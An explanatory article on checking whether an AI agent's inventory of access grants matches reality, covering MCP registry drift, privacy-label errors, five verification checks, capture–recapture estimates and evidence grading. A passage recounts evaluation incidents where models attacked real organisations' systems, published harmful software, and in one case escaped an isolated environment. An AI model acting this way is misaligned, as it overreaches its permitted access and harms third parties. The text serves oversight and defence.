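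As with declared manifests, omissions are usually the most dangerous errors. A wrong description can be as bad if it makes a grant look safer than it is, and a reviewer who only counts the rows won't notice it. Listing a grant the agent doesn't have mostly wastes time. After a leak, for example, investigators might spend a day on a drive connection that ended months earlier.

MCP servers change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry where developers publish them. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change altered the meaning or destination while every identifier stayed the same. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote connection to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations,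 but people who had already installed the servers got no notice, and the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover.

These figures leave out changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) documents some of these changes using the version histories of 515 servers. Their developers added, removed and replaced tools, rewrote descriptions, and changed which inputs were required.

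*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of registry records changed, but only 3.3% of the short descriptions in them did. These rates overstate how often a typical server changes, because about three-quarters of the servers never changed and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes.

Rechecking only the 5% of servers that change most would have caught about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers' descriptions had changed before. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and also checking the whole registry periodically. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the code.

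A tool's behaviour can also change while its description and version number stay the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, keeping each server at a fixed version. Seven of the tools began to give different responses, though that doesn't mean they had gained access to anything.

### What app privacy labels show about self-declared lists

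Many entries in an inventory come from whoever made the tool. App stores have tried something similar on a large scale with privacy labels, in which developers declare what data their apps collect. Apple introduced these labels in 2020 and Google followed in 2022.

*Lalaine* (2022) compared the privacy labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' actual data flows. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) reports that 67% of those labels were inconsistent with what the apps did. It also cites a study of 1,687 apps in which 16% sent data they hadn't declared. The figures probably differ because the second study looked only at network traffic, while the first also analysed the apps' code and counted undisclosed purposes.

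Declarations that an app collects no data deserve particular suspicion. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a study of 1,759 iPhone apps in which 80% of those labelled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking library. An app can contain such a library without using it, so the share that collected data may be lower.

Android's labels seem no better. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites evidence of both over-reporting and under-reporting in Google's labels.

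*AVP-Inspect* (2026) separates two kinds of false label in a test of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In 63.1% of 1,785 violations, the developer had declared nothing about the data. In the other 36.9%, the developer had wrongly stated that the app didn't collect the data. Third-party code produced more of these contradictions than first-party apps did, so some developers may not have known what was in their own product.

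These percentages don't apply to agents, because privacy labels cover only the data an app collects, not everything it could access. But the makers of agent tools can make the same mistakes, because they write a description once, often include other people's code, and see nothing break when the description is wrong. A company's own inventory can be wrong in the same way if the person who set up the agent wrote it from memory.

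### Five checks

The company can check the office assistant's inventory in five steps, starting with those that disturb it least.

#### 1. Compare the settings with the inventory

Checking the inventory repeats the initial search for grants, but software can do most of it. A program exports the assistant's settings, connected accounts, scopes and scheduled jobs, and lists every difference from the inventory. It should also compare hashes of the startup script, the nightly instruction and each tool's description, since their contents can change while their names stay the same. If the export and the inventory use the same manifest format, Dutta and Moharir's comparison program can find the differences.

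A settings check misses anything that isn't a setting, such as the key in the project folder. It also can't detect when software doesn't follow its own settings. For example, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without the required approval.

#### 2. Compare the logs with the inventory

Each logged action should match an entry in the inventory, including the account used and the destination. Logs kept by outside services are the most useful because the assistant can't edit them. If the assistant ever used the database key, the database's log should contain a connection from the employee's computer that no inventory entry explains.

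Logs don't show a hook that hasn't run yet, such as one that runs only on the last day of the year. They may also not distinguish the assistant's actions from the employee's, because the assistant sends mail and changes calendar events through the employee's accounts.

#### 3. Attempt actions that should fail

Suppose that, according to the inventory, the assistant can't change files on the shared drive. To check this, a tester can try to save a dummy file there, using the assistant's machine and credentials. The tester should try every route, including the shell and the drive connector.

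The tester should send the request directly instead of asking the assistant to do it, because the inventory needs to record whether the software would block the request. If the assistant declines, it may be only because the model judged the request unwise, and it might judge differently tomorrow.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for testing whether an agent's code is isolated. An assessor writes at least ten programs that the developer hasn't seen. The programs try to read secrets, write outside the agent's workspace or open a network connection. The assessor runs each one at least five times, and the agent passes only if every attempt fails.

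Even this standard covers only the routes the assessor thinks of, and a capable agent may find another. A passed test can also become outdated as soon as someone changes the configuration.

#### 4. Plant a harmless test grant

The fourth check tests the reviewers instead of the assistant. Someone who isn't a reviewer adds a harmless grant, such as a key to an empty database or a hook that writes the date to a file. The company sees whether the usual checks find it and how long they take.

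A test with planted grants should put one in the settings, one in the project folder and one in an outside account, because a hook in a settings file is much easier to find than a key in an old script. If the reviewers miss a key planted in the project folder, they have probably missed real keys in similar places. Whoever plants the grants should record where they are and set them to expire, so that none stays active and forgotten after the test.

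This check can't reveal a kind of grant that nobody has thought of, since nobody would think to plant one.

#### 5. Require a fresh review when a grant changes

Approval should apply to a particular version of a grant. When a tool's description, a scope or a script changes, the software suspends the grant until someone has reviewed the new version. Kraishan recommends the same when an MCP server moves to a different host, and that users be asked to consent again.

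Reviews may be infrequent enough to avoid bringing back approval fatigue. Bharti counted about two description changes a day for every 1,000 servers in the registry. At that rate, a company with 20 servers would review one description change about every 25 days, plus any changes to tools, scopes and scripts. The company could reduce the work by letting changes that only narrow access take effect automatically.

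If a server's owner changes what a tool does without changing its description, the hash stays the same and nothing triggers a review. *ProbeID* describes a partial solution, in which the company records a tool's responses to test calls when it first accepts the tool, then repeats the calls later and compares the results. In the paper's experiments, two altered tools always passed because none of the test calls reached the changed behaviour. The method also can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly copying data elsewhere.

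### Estimating how many grants are missing

The company can use the overlap between two checks to estimate how many grants both missed. Suppose a settings scan of a much larger agent finds 40 grants, watching the agent run reveals 30, and 24 appear in both lists. The company then knows of 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 grants.

Observation found 24 of the 40 grants in the settings scan, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the agent's grants, then 30 is 60% of the total, which gives

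40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Based on capture–recapture, about four grants are probably still missing from the inventory. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a grant found by one is as likely as any other grant to be found by the other. That is rarely true of an agent's grants. Both checks easily find a mail connector that is listed in the settings and appears in the logs every day, but an unused key in an old folder appears in neither place. When the same grants are easy for both checks to find, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance. Because the calculation divides by the overlap, its estimate of the total is then too low.

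For example, suppose the agent also has ten old keys that neither check could have found. The real total is 60, but the three counts are still 40, 30 and 24, so the estimate is still 50.

The estimate can also be too high if each check mostly finds what the other misses, because the overlap shrinks. For example, a settings scan is good at finding dormant hooks, while observation is good at finding stray credentials in use. If the two checks had only 20 grants in common, the estimate would rise to 60. Shared blind spots are probably the more common problem, so the company should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

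Even if the checks were independent, chance alone could easily make the estimate of 50 wrong by about five. Both checks also must cover the same period and count grants the same way, since one mail connector in the settings might appear in the logs as separate permissions to read and send. The method is of little use for the office assistant, which has only eleven grants.

The estimate doesn't show where the missing grants are. If it suggests that many are missing, the company should search by a third method, such as asking the owners of sensitive systems which keys are valid.

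### Internet access that the test design had ruled out

A serious example of a false record came to light in July 2026. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills in simulated networks built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither knew about the open connection until that month's review. Anthropic's fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, covers four incidents involving seven test runs. The earliest was in January, about six months before anyone noticed the connection.

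In each incident, a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the runs affected the same company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

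Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the company's logs hadn't revealed the problem. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of suspicious activity because the models' task was to attack things.

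#### What a verified inventory would have prevented

Checking the inventory against the running machines would probably have prevented all four incidents, provided that someone then closed the internet connection. A tester could have checked by trying to load an outside web page from one of the machines. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Copying the inventory from the test design would have made matters worse, because everyone would have had another document stating that there was no internet access.

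The check would have had to be repeated, because a test environment can change between runs. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

The false record may have affected the models as well as the people. Anthropic thinks telling a model it had no internet access may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now recommends writing such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

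A verified inventory wouldn't have corrected the models' behaviour. In its September account, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

Two other incidents from the same summer show the limits more clearly. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. An inventory would have listed that access correctly. In a separate test, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. In that case, the settings could have matched the inventory, and an ordinary attempt to reach the internet could have failed as it should.

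Most of this account comes from Anthropic and Irregular, which both have an interest in how people divide the blame. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents.

#### Searching more than once

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents. It missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the missed runs in August while collecting records for METR, and found the fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

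The capture–recapture formula, applied to the first and last searches, gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no incidents are missing. But the numbers are too small to support much confidence, and the searches weren't independent. Both relied on AI to review the records, so both could have missed an incident that AI reviewers tend to overlook.

### Grading the evidence for each entry

An inventory entry such as "no internet access" looks the same whether someone copied it from a design document or tested it that morning. AgentStripes (Naik et al.) addresses this problem in its ratings of released agent versions, which cover 40 safeguards and other good practices. Each practice gets a score from 0 to 3 for how well the agent implements it and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence.

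The evidence grades would suit an inventory too. For the claim that the office assistant can't open the customer database, they might look like this:

| Grade | Source of evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Documentation | The setup guide states that the assistant has no database access |
| E2 | Code or configuration | A reviewer has read the firewall rule that blocks the connection |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | The team that set up the assistant tried to connect, failed and kept the records |
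| E4 | Published tests that anyone can rerun | The team publishes a script that repeats the attempt |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests | A security reviewer tries to connect from a copy of the assistant's machine |
| E5b | Tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | An outside firm tries to connect |

AgentStripes combines the scores and evidence into a level from 0 to 7 stripes. An agent can earn up to two stripes from documentation and code, but needs evidence from actual runs to earn more. A result applies only to the version assessed and expires when the developer releases a new one.

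The researchers applied the system to 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 received no definite level because the evidence the language models judged lacked the necessary files. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the evidence, so a project's level depended heavily on which files were included.

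Nobody has yet shown that agents with more stripes cause fewer problems, and the researchers set the thresholds by their own judgement. In the version they tested, least privilege could raise an agent's score but not lower it, so an agent with far too much access received no penalty. They plan to change that rule in the next version.

A company can use the evidence grades without the stripes. It would give each inventory entry a grade and the date of the evidence, and could require stronger evidence for more serious claims. For example, documentation may be enough for the claim that the assistant can read the calendar, but the claim that it can't open the customer database needs a recent test.
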